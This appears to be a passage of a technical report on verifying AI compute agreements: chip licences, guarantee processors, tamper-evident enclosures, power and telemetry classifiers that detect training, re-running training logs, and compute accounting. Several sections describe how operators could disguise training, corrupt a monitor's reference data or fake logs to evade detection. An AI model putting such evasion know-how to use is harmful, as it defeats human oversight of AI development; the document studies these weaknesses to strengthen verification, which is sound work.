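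Expiring licences could be especially useful for hardwired chips, because the model's weights are fixed in the metal and can't be corrected. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a model after thousands of chips had been sold, the authority could let the licences lapse. The owners would lose the use of their hardware through no fault of their own, so they would probably want the rules to guarantee compensation.

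### A separate processor beside the accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine these functions in one system. Its main component, the guarantee processor, is the monitoring processor described earlier, which sits in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator. This processor would attest to its own software and keep signed records, and it would enforce rules if its owners or governments chose.

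Because the processor is separate, its designers can publish its design without revealing how the accelerator works. It could also have its own keys. This would help with in-house chips, because a regulator could check records from a device that neither Google nor Amazon had made.

In Petrie and Aarne's preferred design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. The network card could take on this role because it already handles traffic between servers, it can read the accelerator's memory, and operators can replace it with another manufacturer's. The guarantee processor could also repeat a small part of the accelerator's calculations to check the results. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing units, so repeating the work of one would take about 1/192 of the GPU's power.

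The rules are "flexible" in that they could be updated as AI changes. Petrie and colleagues suggest that only an agreed group, such as a majority of participating states, should be able to sign an update. The guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless the owner installed an update about every three months.

No one has built the full system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it conceptual and recommends developing offline licensing in parallel. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and rule complexity.

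### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

Any of these systems will fail if the operator can open the hardware and change it unnoticed. Tamper-evident seals guard against that, but FlexHEG's designers also want a more ambitious enclosure that erases the secret keys when attacked and, optionally, destroys the accelerator by blowing many tiny fuses.

Ansari prefers tamper evidence partly because physical attacks are hard to repeat at scale. A state laboratory might defeat one chip, but defeating thousands would be expensive and probably leave traces. Ansari thinks the more serious danger from states is a backdoor added before the chips leave the factory, which no enclosure would stop.

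Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough for checking what has already happened, but they want the stronger enclosure for promises about the future. Suppose a state promises never to train a model above a certain size and then openly abandons the agreement. The other states would learn nothing new from a broken seal, and the chips would still work. An enclosure that destroyed the chips would at least stop the state from using them.

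Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the system is for. Seals and regular inspections can be enough for usage records, but licences need a stronger enclosure if the operator is willing to cheat openly. It is not clear that such an enclosure can be built for AI chips. IBM and Private Machines sell four small security devices with the highest US government rating for physical protection, but an accelerator produces far more heat and has to exchange far more data with the outside. A false alarm could also cause the enclosure to destroy very expensive hardware.

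A middle option is to build a mesh of fine conductors into the enclosure wall and derive the secret key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the wall would change those properties and so destroy the key. This needs no battery, but reading the mesh can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks.

### How close these systems are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". It rates none of the mechanisms below as "currently deployable".

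| Mechanism | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation with existing commercial technology | Near-term | Adapting it for regulators |
| Remote attestation that resists a state | Requires R&D | Physical attacks by the owner |
| Attestation of an AI workload | Requires R&D | Covering large clusters |
| Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
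| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Physical security and complex checking software |
| Off-switches controlled by licences | Requires R&D | Years of chip design |
| Approval by several parties before each training run | Speculative | No prototype or agreed way to manage keys |

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, not a survey of engineers. Part of the case against workload attestation was already out of date when the paper appeared. Ansari wrote that GPU confidential computing did not support several GPUs at once, but Nvidia already offered its eight-GPU mode on Hopper. That mode and Yin and Wang's tests on Blackwell weaken the objection, though physical attacks and very large clusters remain problems.

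Ansari cites an estimate that security features inside the chip would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If work began in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

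Governments can most easily require new features while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari warns that this leverage may not last, and in Ansari's pessimistic scenario it fades by about 2032. Firmware updates and add-on devices could arrive sooner, but add-ons are easier to disconnect, and firmware depends on the chip's existing security.

### Backdoors, central control and security flaws

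A country that imports AI chips may suspect that a processor installed to monitor them is also a backdoor for spying or sabotage. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the processor's design, destructively inspecting random samples, and taking the majority result from processors made by three manufacturers. They also suggest using FPGAs for some of the checking, because their regular structure may make them easier to inspect. These measures would make a backdoor harder to hide, though physical inspection still has limits. Most of Nvidia's current system is closed, so the proposals don't provide assurance about it.

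A second worry is that a government able to withhold licences could shut down another country's data centres in a trade dispute. Ansari thinks many states would find that unacceptable however good the engineering was. Petrie and colleagues reply that any rule could require approval from several states, or that the devices could verify claims without enforcing anything. In their view, such devices would give governments no coercive power they don't already have.

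That reply is only partly convincing. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could make surveillance easier, and a power that governments already have becomes more dangerous when it is easier to use. FlexHEG's flexibility also weakens the promise, because a later update could add enforcement to a device that a country had accepted only for verification. The country would have to care as much about who can sign updates as about what the first version does.

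A flaw in a widely used guarantee processor might let operators forge records on every accelerator that contains the processor. Software updates can repair some flaws, but if the cryptography in a signature-checking circuit becomes obsolete, they can't replace the circuit, because it is built into the silicon. Petrie and colleagues would therefore combine the devices with site inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. They accept that if states trusted each other enough, those simpler methods might make FlexHEG unnecessary.

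## Identifying work from telemetry and power draw

Attestation does not show whether a chip is training a model or running one. To find out, a verifier can look at how much power the chip draws, how full its memory is, and how these change from moment to moment. Telemetry is the set of readings that a chip reports about itself. A side channel is a physical trace that someone can measure from outside the chip, such as the current in a power cable.

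### The trace that training leaves

The forward and backward passes draw power in fairly similar ways, but the chip's current drops during the optimizer update, which inference doesn't have. For each weight, the update does perhaps a dozen simple operations and moves more than 16 bytes to or from memory, counting the weight, its gradient and its running averages. That is less than one operation per byte, far too few to keep the arithmetic units busy, so most of the chip is waiting for memory.

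Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by an Nvidia H200. Each training update appeared as a short, deep dip in the current, with more of the remaining signal at low frequencies than in the other phases. They found that this pattern helped identify training more than any other feature did.

Training on many chips makes their power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle. The chips calculate for a while, then exchange gradients over the network, and they draw less power during the exchange. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second on all the chips together. A chatbot server has no such regular cycle, because it adds and removes users' requests at every step.

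To tell training from inference, a verifier has to look at how a chip's readings change over time, because a single snapshot is not enough. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tried 286 ways of running inference on an H100 and found that 101 of them did about as many operations per byte as training does.

### How a classifier labels a recording

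Software can learn to recognise these patterns from labelled examples. The two studies use much the same method:

1. The software cuts a recording into windows a few seconds long.
2. For each window it calculates features, such as how much the power varies and how regularly it repeats.
3. A random forest, which is a collection of several hundred decision trees, sorts the window. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features that ends in a label, and the trees vote.
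4. A first forest separates AI work from everything else. A second separates training from inference.

The verifier chooses how many votes count as "training". A low threshold catches more training but also flags more innocent work.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory in use and clock speed, and read them once a second. They made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier labelled 98.2% of time windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. When they trained it without one GPU model and then tested it on that model, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%.

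Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current, around the power cables of a single H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. They did not use the chip's own readings. Their 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data.

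The inference recordings behind the 97% figure were all of models reading prompts, not writing answers. Chatbots spend much of their time writing, which loads the chip quite differently. Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimizer update, which a five-second sample of a slower training run might miss.

### When the operator disguises training

An operator who knows about the classifier can alter training to look like something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then improved the classifier, producing 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught every family once it had seen examples. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they removed one family at a time from its examples. It then caught an average of 95.2% of the disguised training, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.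 Detection of the disguises designed with that knowledge ranged from 43% to 87%.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings with four disguises. A classifier that had seen the other three caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% for the hardest one, depending on the model. They then added a rule that looks specifically for the dip left by the optimizer update:

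dip depth = 1 − (lowest average current over 20 milliseconds) / (median current)

If the current is usually 10 amps and briefly averages 3.2, the dip has a depth of 0.68, which was typical of the hardest disguise. With a threshold of 0.32 and a check on the frequencies in the dip, detection rose to between 98 and 100%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule caused no extra false alarms on the ordinary recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had held back for testing.

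Gargiulo and Kulp found that the disguises also cut training speed by 28.1% to 69.3%. If the same loss applied to a large run that normally takes 90 days, it would take 125 to 293 days. That would deter most companies, though a government with a secret programme might accept it.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, especially when training uses several GPUs, where they caught each disguise at least 99.6% of the time. This seems a little optimistic, because their largest test used eight GPUs in one server and they did not try disguises that rewrite the chip's low-level code. Detection was also weakest against new disguises, and a state would keep its best ones secret. The earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this kind of classification as probably difficult against a state, but perhaps feasible if inspectors get temporary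 access to the operator's code.

### Who controls the reading

Reading Nvidia's telemetry counters once a second does not measurably slow the chip, whereas one of Nvidia's more detailed measuring tools makes the work take at least 13 times as long. The counters also don't directly reveal a model's weights or training data.

This works well for a cloud company checking whether a customer is secretly training a model, because the customer controls the programs on the rented GPU but the company controls the software that reads the counters. It works much less well for a regulator checking the cloud company, which could make up the readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Signed readings would help only if the company could not alter or replace them before they were signed.

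Rahman and Tajdari found that a cheap, ordinary smart plug can help catch some inconsistencies. They used one to compare a desktop computer's total power with what the GPU reported. During normal AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used about 68 to 80 watts. Under some disguises it used 180 to 230 watts, which the GPU's own counters could not show.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) consider a verifier who can't visit the GPU and trusts neither it nor the computer around it. The verifier sends puzzles to the GPU and times the answers, which arrive late if the chip is busy with other work. The researchers built three kinds of puzzle: a search that uses many cores at once, a long chain of steps that must run in order, and large matrix multiplications. On T4 and H100 GPUs, all three took longer while a language model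 was running.

The chip solves the search puzzle by trying random inputs until one works. If each try succeeds with probability p, a puzzle takes 1/p tries on average, but the standard deviation of the solving time is about as large as the mean. Averaging over n puzzles reduces the relative error to roughly 1/√n, so 300 puzzles leave an error of about 6%. Solving times for the sequential puzzle vary much less.

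In the fourth test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for an answer that depends on the data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. The test leaves the operator only 20 gigabytes, which is enough to run a model with 7 billion weights but not to train it in the usual way.

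The test uses little power but takes three quarters of the memory away from legitimate work. Monfared and colleagues also give no error rates, and their tests show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, not that it is training. The puzzles can't distinguish one H100 from another, so a correct answer doesn't prove which chip produced it.

An external probe avoids most of these problems because the verifier owns it, so the operator can change the reading only by changing the work. But somebody has to install a probe on each GPU, protect it from tampering and probably keep inspectors on site. Operators may also object that a fast probe reveals too much, since researchers have used side channels to recover the structure of neural networks, their weights and users' text. A slower probe might be a reasonable compromise, since accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their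 sampling rate 256-fold.

### Looking for anything undeclared

A classifier needs examples of AI training workloads, and may fail on disguises that those examples don't include. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that learns only what the permitted work looks like. The operator declares what the GPU will do, the verifier records the current during that work, and the monitor later flags anything that looks different.

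The monitor uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random points on random features. Unusual windows end up alone after far fewer splits than typical ones, so the average number of splits needed to isolate a window measures how unusual it is. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95% of windows in a separate recording of declared work scored below it. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. This helps less than it might because neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds.

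Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current measurements on one H200. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. On the test day, he hid training inside declared inference for periods of 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

Those episodes covered only one kind of disguise. In shorter tests of others, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows, but Kimpson did not include the hardest disguise from the earlier studies or try to design one to evade this monitor. His language model was also tiny, with 168 million weights.

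An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran ordinary non-AI programs that were not on the list, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. That is the right response under an agreement that requires operators to declare everything, but such alarms would be useless to a cloud company whose customers can run whatever they like.

The recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference, are the weak point. If the verifier forgot to record the GPU while idle, the monitor would raise alarms almost constantly during idle time, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A more dangerous mistake is to include idle time in the data used to set the alarm threshold but not in the data used to define normal activity. Idle windows then look unusual and push the threshold so high that hidden training doesn't trigger an alarm either. In Kimpson's test of this mistake,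 the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Training that gets into the reference can also stop the monitor from detecting hidden training, so inspectors need to be sure what the chip is doing while they record.

A verifier can test the monitor by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's undisguised training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. A monitor that passes this test may still miss disguised training. The verifier also needs to record the declared work on several days, because a monitor using a short reference recording from one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

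### False alarms across 10,000 chips

Kimpson's monitor watched 8.8 hours of declared work and raised one alarm. If the same rate held for each of 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would face

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,140 alarms an hour

A single alarm is very weak evidence about the false-alarm rate, though. If false alarms occur independently, one in 8.8 hours gives a 95% confidence interval from one every 350 hours to one every 1.6 hours. For 10,000 GPUs, that is about 30 to 6,300 false alarms an hour.

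The figure is even less certain for inference. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm came. The monitor ran for only 0.475 hours (28 minutes) of declared inference and raised no alarm. With no alarms in t hours, the 95% upper limit on the hourly rate is roughly 3/t, or 6.3 alarms an hour here. Kimpson's data therefore can't rule out 63,000 alarms an hour in a building with 10,000 GPUs running inference.

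Much longer tests would settle this. To show that 10,000 GPUs would together raise no more than one false alarm a day, a verifier would need about 720,000 GPU-hours without an alarm, which those GPUs would accumulate in three days. The difficulty would be making sure that none of them did undeclared work in that time.

High accuracy doesn't solve the problem for classifiers either. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 GPUs are training and the rest are doing permitted work. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would flag about 99 of the GPUs that are training and 303 of the others, so three out of four flags would be wrong.

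Inspectors don't have to investigate every alarm, however. If each false alarm lasted a minute, a rate of 1,140 an hour would mean about 19 GPUs in alarm at any moment. A hidden training run on 1,000 GPUs would set off far more than that, so the verifier could ignore anything below, say, 100 simultaneous alarms. This assumes false alarms on different GPUs are unrelated. A software update or a newly declared model could set off false alarms on thousands of GPUs at once, so the operator would have to tell the verifier about such changes in advance.

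### One meter for a whole building

A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes, but a verifier could learn little from the amount of electricity alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 chips comparable to the H100 would draw about 10 megawatts, which electricity companies would notice but could not distinguish from the demand of other large users.

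A faster meter might detect the rhythm of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. The rhythm is hard to detect mainly because it drifts. Each step waits for the slowest GPU, so an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A test for one exact frequency then misses the rhythm.

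The software uses Viterbi tracking, a technique borrowed from sonar. It measures the strength of every frequency in short stretches of the recording, then looks for the path through these frequencies with the highest total strength, allowing only small changes in frequency from one stretch to the next. A training run should leave a strong path that wanders gradually, while inference spreads its fluctuations over many frequencies.

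In the simulations, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at a data centre that runs no training. Only one of the eight disguises tested worked, and at its strongest it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the tracker still detected at least 87% of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93 to 267% more computation.

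All the power readings came from a mathematical model rather than a real data centre. The researchers chose the model's inference fluctuations, although they deliberately made them large. Other work that repeats about once a second could also look like training. These results justify testing the method at a real site, but are not yet strong enough to rely on.

| Method | Who could falsify the reading | What the verifier needs | Evidence so far |
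|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's counters | Whoever controls the computer's software | Access to the counters, or signed readings | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once |
| Timed puzzles and memory test | Nobody directly, though another chip of the same model might answer | A network connection and space in the GPU's memory | T4 and H100, no error rates |
| Current probe with a classifier | Someone who can reach the probe | A probe on each GPU and examples of training | One H200 |
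| Current probe with declared work | Someone who can reach the probe or corrupt the reference | A probe on each GPU and supervised recordings | One H200, one small model |
| Building power meter | Someone who can reach the meter | A secure meter on every power supply | Simulations |

### Chips other than Nvidia's

These studies cover many Nvidia GPUs but no other company's chips. Rahman and Tajdari list AMD and Huawei GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia as gaps for later work. Any conclusions about these chips have to come from their designs.

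The optimizer update moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic on any chip with external memory, so a TPU or Trainium would probably also show a change in power during it. It is unknown how clear that change would be, and a classifier fitted to Nvidia GPUs might well not recognise it. Rahman and Tajdari found that classifiers fitted to a single consumer GPU were often right less than half the time on data-centre GPUs, although Nvidia made both.

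A classifier can fail on new recordings even when they come from the same model of GPU. Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own H200 recordings. The version trained on disguised workloads detected training in all three of the hardest hidden runs, but it also flagged as training every window in which the model was processing prompts. The other version flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the hidden runs completely.

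Kimpson's approach looks more attractive for in-house chips, because a verifier can't easily buy a TPU to collect examples of training but could record declared work on the operator's own machines. Telemetry from a TPU would be weaker evidence, because Google both designs and runs the chip.

Groq's LPU might be the easiest programmable chip to check, because its compiler can predict the power draw. A verifier with the compiled program could in principle calculate the expected power trace and compare it with a probe's reading, without a reference recording. But the operator would have to share that program, and a real power supply might blur the fine detail in the measured trace.

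A hardwired chip such as Taalas's HC1 has only one base model, so a verifier should have fewer signatures to learn. The verifier might need to record the chip processing prompts, generating answers and sitting idle, with a few adapters and conversation lengths. Having fewer cases to record would make it less likely that one is missed. But there is also less to find out about such a chip, since its base model is fixed. An FPGA would take more work, because each new configuration creates a different circuit and probably needs new reference recordings.

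### Limits on the amount of hidden work

A verifier who can't identify the work might still hope to limit its amount, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson and his two co-authors examined this in a separate paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). They describe a chip's power as

P = r·F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as cooling and idling. The meter shows only P. If r can vary, a small amount of expensive work and a large amount of cheap work can draw exactly the same power.

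On an Nvidia A100, r varied about 25-fold, from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation. Most of the variation came from the number format, but the numbers being multiplied also mattered. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used a 16-bit format, that work could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The verifier has to allow for the higher figure, so if the declared work used less, the difference could have powered hidden work.

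The chip also needs enough spare time for the hidden work. If h is the share of its capacity that the declared work uses, the most hidden work that the meter can't rule out is

β(h) = min(s·h + b, γ·(1 − h))

The first expression is the energy limit, where s reflects the uncertainty in the energy per declared operation and b reflects the uncertainty in P₀. The second is the time limit, where γ is the speed of the hidden operations relative to the declared ones. The A100 measurements give s ≈ 2.14 and b ≈ 0.26, and γ is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. The verifier therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do if it spent the whole time on 16-bit operations.

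This is a worst case, because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once. The researchers also constructed a more realistic schedule that could still hide at least 41%. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can repeat the declared work and measure the energy it needs. Combined with the strictest of the other conditions they considered, this reduced the possible hidden work to 5.9% of the chip's capacity.

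## Checking declared work by re-running it

Power readings can suggest that a chip is training a model, but not which model or on what data. To find out, a verifier can ask the operator for a detailed log of the work, rerun parts of the work and check whether the results match. This gives much stronger evidence, as long as the log covers everything the chips did and the verifier has a computer that can reproduce the operator's numbers.

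### The procedure

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed this approach for large training runs. It adapts "proof-of-learning", a method for showing who trained a model. The real developer has the intermediate results of training, while someone who stole the finished model does not. The check works like this:

1. During training, the operator saves a checkpoint every n steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. The operator also keeps the settings, the training data in the order used, and the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices.
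2. The operator commits to these files by giving the verifier their hashes.
3. The verifier picks some segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. The operator loads the files for those segments into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have secured and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
5. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the n steps on the recorded data and compares its weights with the operator's next checkpoint.

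A segment passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the operator's checkpoint, W′ is the cluster's version, and the bars stand for the distance between them (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The allowance ε covers small, innocent differences. The cluster reports only whether the segment passed, so the verifier never sees the data or the weights. The same cluster can test whether the training followed the rules, for example by counting its operations or measuring the model's skill at writing cyberattacks.

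Baker and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of work. The verifier checks inference by repeating a random sample of prompts, and checks a physics simulation by repeating the steps between two saved states.

The operator has to store a lot of data. A single checkpoint of a large model may take terabytes. Text is much cheaper to keep, and Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts and answers for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of inference. But prompts may contain medical records or state secrets. The verifier could pick its sample from the hashes soon after the work is done, so that the operator can delete everything else.

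### How many segments to check

The formula for sampling chips also works for segments. If a fraction f of them is false and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Re-running declared work doesn't destroy anything, unlike opening chips. If 1% of the segments in a log are false, re-running 300 randomly chosen segments has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, so in a log of 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the work.

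If the test detects only half of the false segments, the verifier needs about 600 checks for the same result. A single false segment among 100,000 would probably go undetected, since 300 checks have only a 0.3% chance of including it.

### Faking a log

An operator can misrepresent a training run with a single false segment. For example, it could join the first half of one run to the second half of another and present them as a single run. Only the segment at the join would be false, so random checks would almost certainly miss it. Baker and colleagues recommend also running a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

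An operator could also try to produce a log that passes the checks without doing the work it describes. In a simple example from Shavit, the operator claims that a trained model's weights are just the random numbers from which training started. The rules could prevent this by requiring every run to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a public program. This would also stop an operator from splitting one long run into several short ones, because the later ones would not start from random weights.

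A more sophisticated cheat might design training data that leads from one chosen checkpoint to another. This is much harder if an agreed random process sets the order of the data. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint performs better on the examples it was just trained on than on other examples, as models normally do. Experiments have given these defences some support, but only on a limited scale. Random ordering doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. This is a serious gap because developers of leading models now use a lot of reinforcement learning.

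The operator could also write the program to deceive the verifier. It might ignore the gradients and copy in finished weights that the operator has hidden in the training data. Re-running the program on the trusted cluster would copy in the same weights, so the results would match perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the operator to divide the program into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. The verifier could then replace the backward pass with its own version and check that the update uses only the gradients.

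None of these tests is provably secure, and researchers have found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning method. Shavit points out that the verifier has an advantage because the operator must commit to a log before knowing which tests it will face. The verifier can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A state that could probably beat the published tests might still find the risk of failing a secret one hard to accept.

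### Connecting the log to the chips

An accurate log can still leave out a forbidden training run. Shavit therefore proposes that each chip's firmware pause the chip at random moments, copy the weights in its memory and record a hash of them. The operator would later have to produce a training log that leads to those weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check that nobody had disabled the firmware.

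The number of inspections a verifier needs depends heavily on the size of run it wants to catch. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, and each chip records its weights once every ten days on average. If the limit is about 10²⁵ operations, around 770 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a run of twice that size within 30 days of its end. If the limit is 3 × 10²³, roughly the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, the verifier needs about 24,000 inspections a year.

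This scheme relies on built-in security features that many older accelerators lack. Data centres also use accelerators for work such as climate modelling, which has no weights to record. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until there is a reliable way to tell such work from training.

A verifier can avoid relying on the chips by recording the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would do this for a whole data centre. Like the simple monitoring chip that Harack and colleagues proposed, it would give the verifier hashes of the traffic, but neither side would have to trust a processor that the other controls.

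The gateway first overwrites the parts of each data packet that the operator could use to hide a message, such as freely chosen connection numbers. The replacements are random numbers that the two sides generate together, so neither can choose them. The gateway then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message. Finally, it hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, lets the operator see everything the verifier receives.

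Later, the verifier picks a hash and asks for the prompts and answers behind it. A trusted facility confirms that they match the hash, then re-runs the prompts on the declared model to see whether it gives the same answers.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If the operator sends every token separately in a wrapper of about 200 bytes, the traffic comes to 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives to store a year's traffic would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They recommend sending at least ten tokens together, which would cut the amount considerably. Grouping would also protect privacy, because a verifier could work out a one-token answer by hashing every token the model can produce.

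By the paper's estimates, part of a single $4,000 FPGA could hash all this traffic. However, the paper presents a design and estimates, not a test of a working gateway. Its software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of the traffic in the example.

The gateway also misses anything that doesn't pass through it, such as a finished model carried out on a drive. An operator could also train a forbidden model and leave it inside for later use. To detect that, the verifier has to know whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running.

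### Compute accounting

In compute accounting, the verifier adds up the work it has confirmed and compares the total with what the chips did. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 30 days:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If the verifier confirms 95% of this, about 5 × 10²³ operations remain unexplained. That is more than training GPT-3 took and nearly as much as training Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. Both are far behind today's leading models, but the unexplained total grows with time and would reach about 6 × 10²⁴ operations after a year.

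The verifier must also confirm that the chips ran at 40%, which is difficult because no meter counts operations directly. If the true figure were 45%, the chips would have done another 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the unexplained amount in the example.

Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by counting hours of chip use. The verifier estimates how many hours the declared work needed if the operator ran it efficiently:

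hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

The 10,000 chips ran for 7.2 million chip-hours. If 40% is the best utilisation anyone could achieve, the declared work accounts for all of them. If the verifier thinks good engineers could have reached 50%, the work accounts for only 5.76 million, and the other 20% look suspicious even if the operator is honest but inefficient. Baker and colleagues propose helping such operators improve their software. They also suggest using power readings, either to estimate the number of operations from the energy used or to check that the chips' power pattern fits the declared work. The energy estimate is likely to be imprecise because the energy per operation varies so much.

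An operator could also exaggerate its declared work to free up chip time for undeclared work. It might report the same job twice, or add calculations to the declared program that its chips never ran. Checking for duplicates would expose the repeated job, but Baker and colleagues consider the added calculations harder to detect.

### RAND's six layers

Re-running and power sensors together form one of the six layers in the RAND proposal. Baker and colleagues intend each layer to be able to check compliance without the others, so that a state would have to defeat all six to cheat safely.

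| Layer | How it can expose a false declaration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips sign a record of their code and data | Hard to secure, and operators may have to replace existing chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between the chips doesn't fit the declared work | The fastest links would need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and re-running | Samples don't match, or chip-hours remain unexplained | Needs trusted clusters and leaves a margin of error |
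| Whistleblowers | Staff report what they know | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies or intercepted messages reveal the work | Other countries may be unable to confirm the evidence |

Each layer has to establish that the declared work is genuine, that it follows the rules, that the known chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. Someone trying to cheat only needs to get around the weakest of these checks.

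The human layers of verification could make a false training log riskier to produce. Faking one would probably require engineers who understand both the real run and the invented one, and any of them could reveal the deception. Many people contribute to large models. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

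### Why honest re-runs give different results

Re-running work to check it is not simple, because different computers can get different answers. AI chips round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

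A large matrix multiplication adds thousands of numbers for each result. A GPU splits the sum among many small units and combines the parts, while a CPU may add the numbers one after another. Two generations of GPU can also divide the sum differently. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes a deterministic computation, which gives the same result every time on one machine, from a reproducible one, which gives the same result on different hardware. Most AI software has a setting that makes computations deterministic, but this doesn't guarantee that they are reproducible.

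Even the same chip can give different answers to the same prompt, because servers process several users' prompts together in a batch. When the batch size changes, the software may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size altered 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens. At a rate of 1%, only about one 300-token answer in 20 would stay the same. After the first different token, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the answer can be very different.

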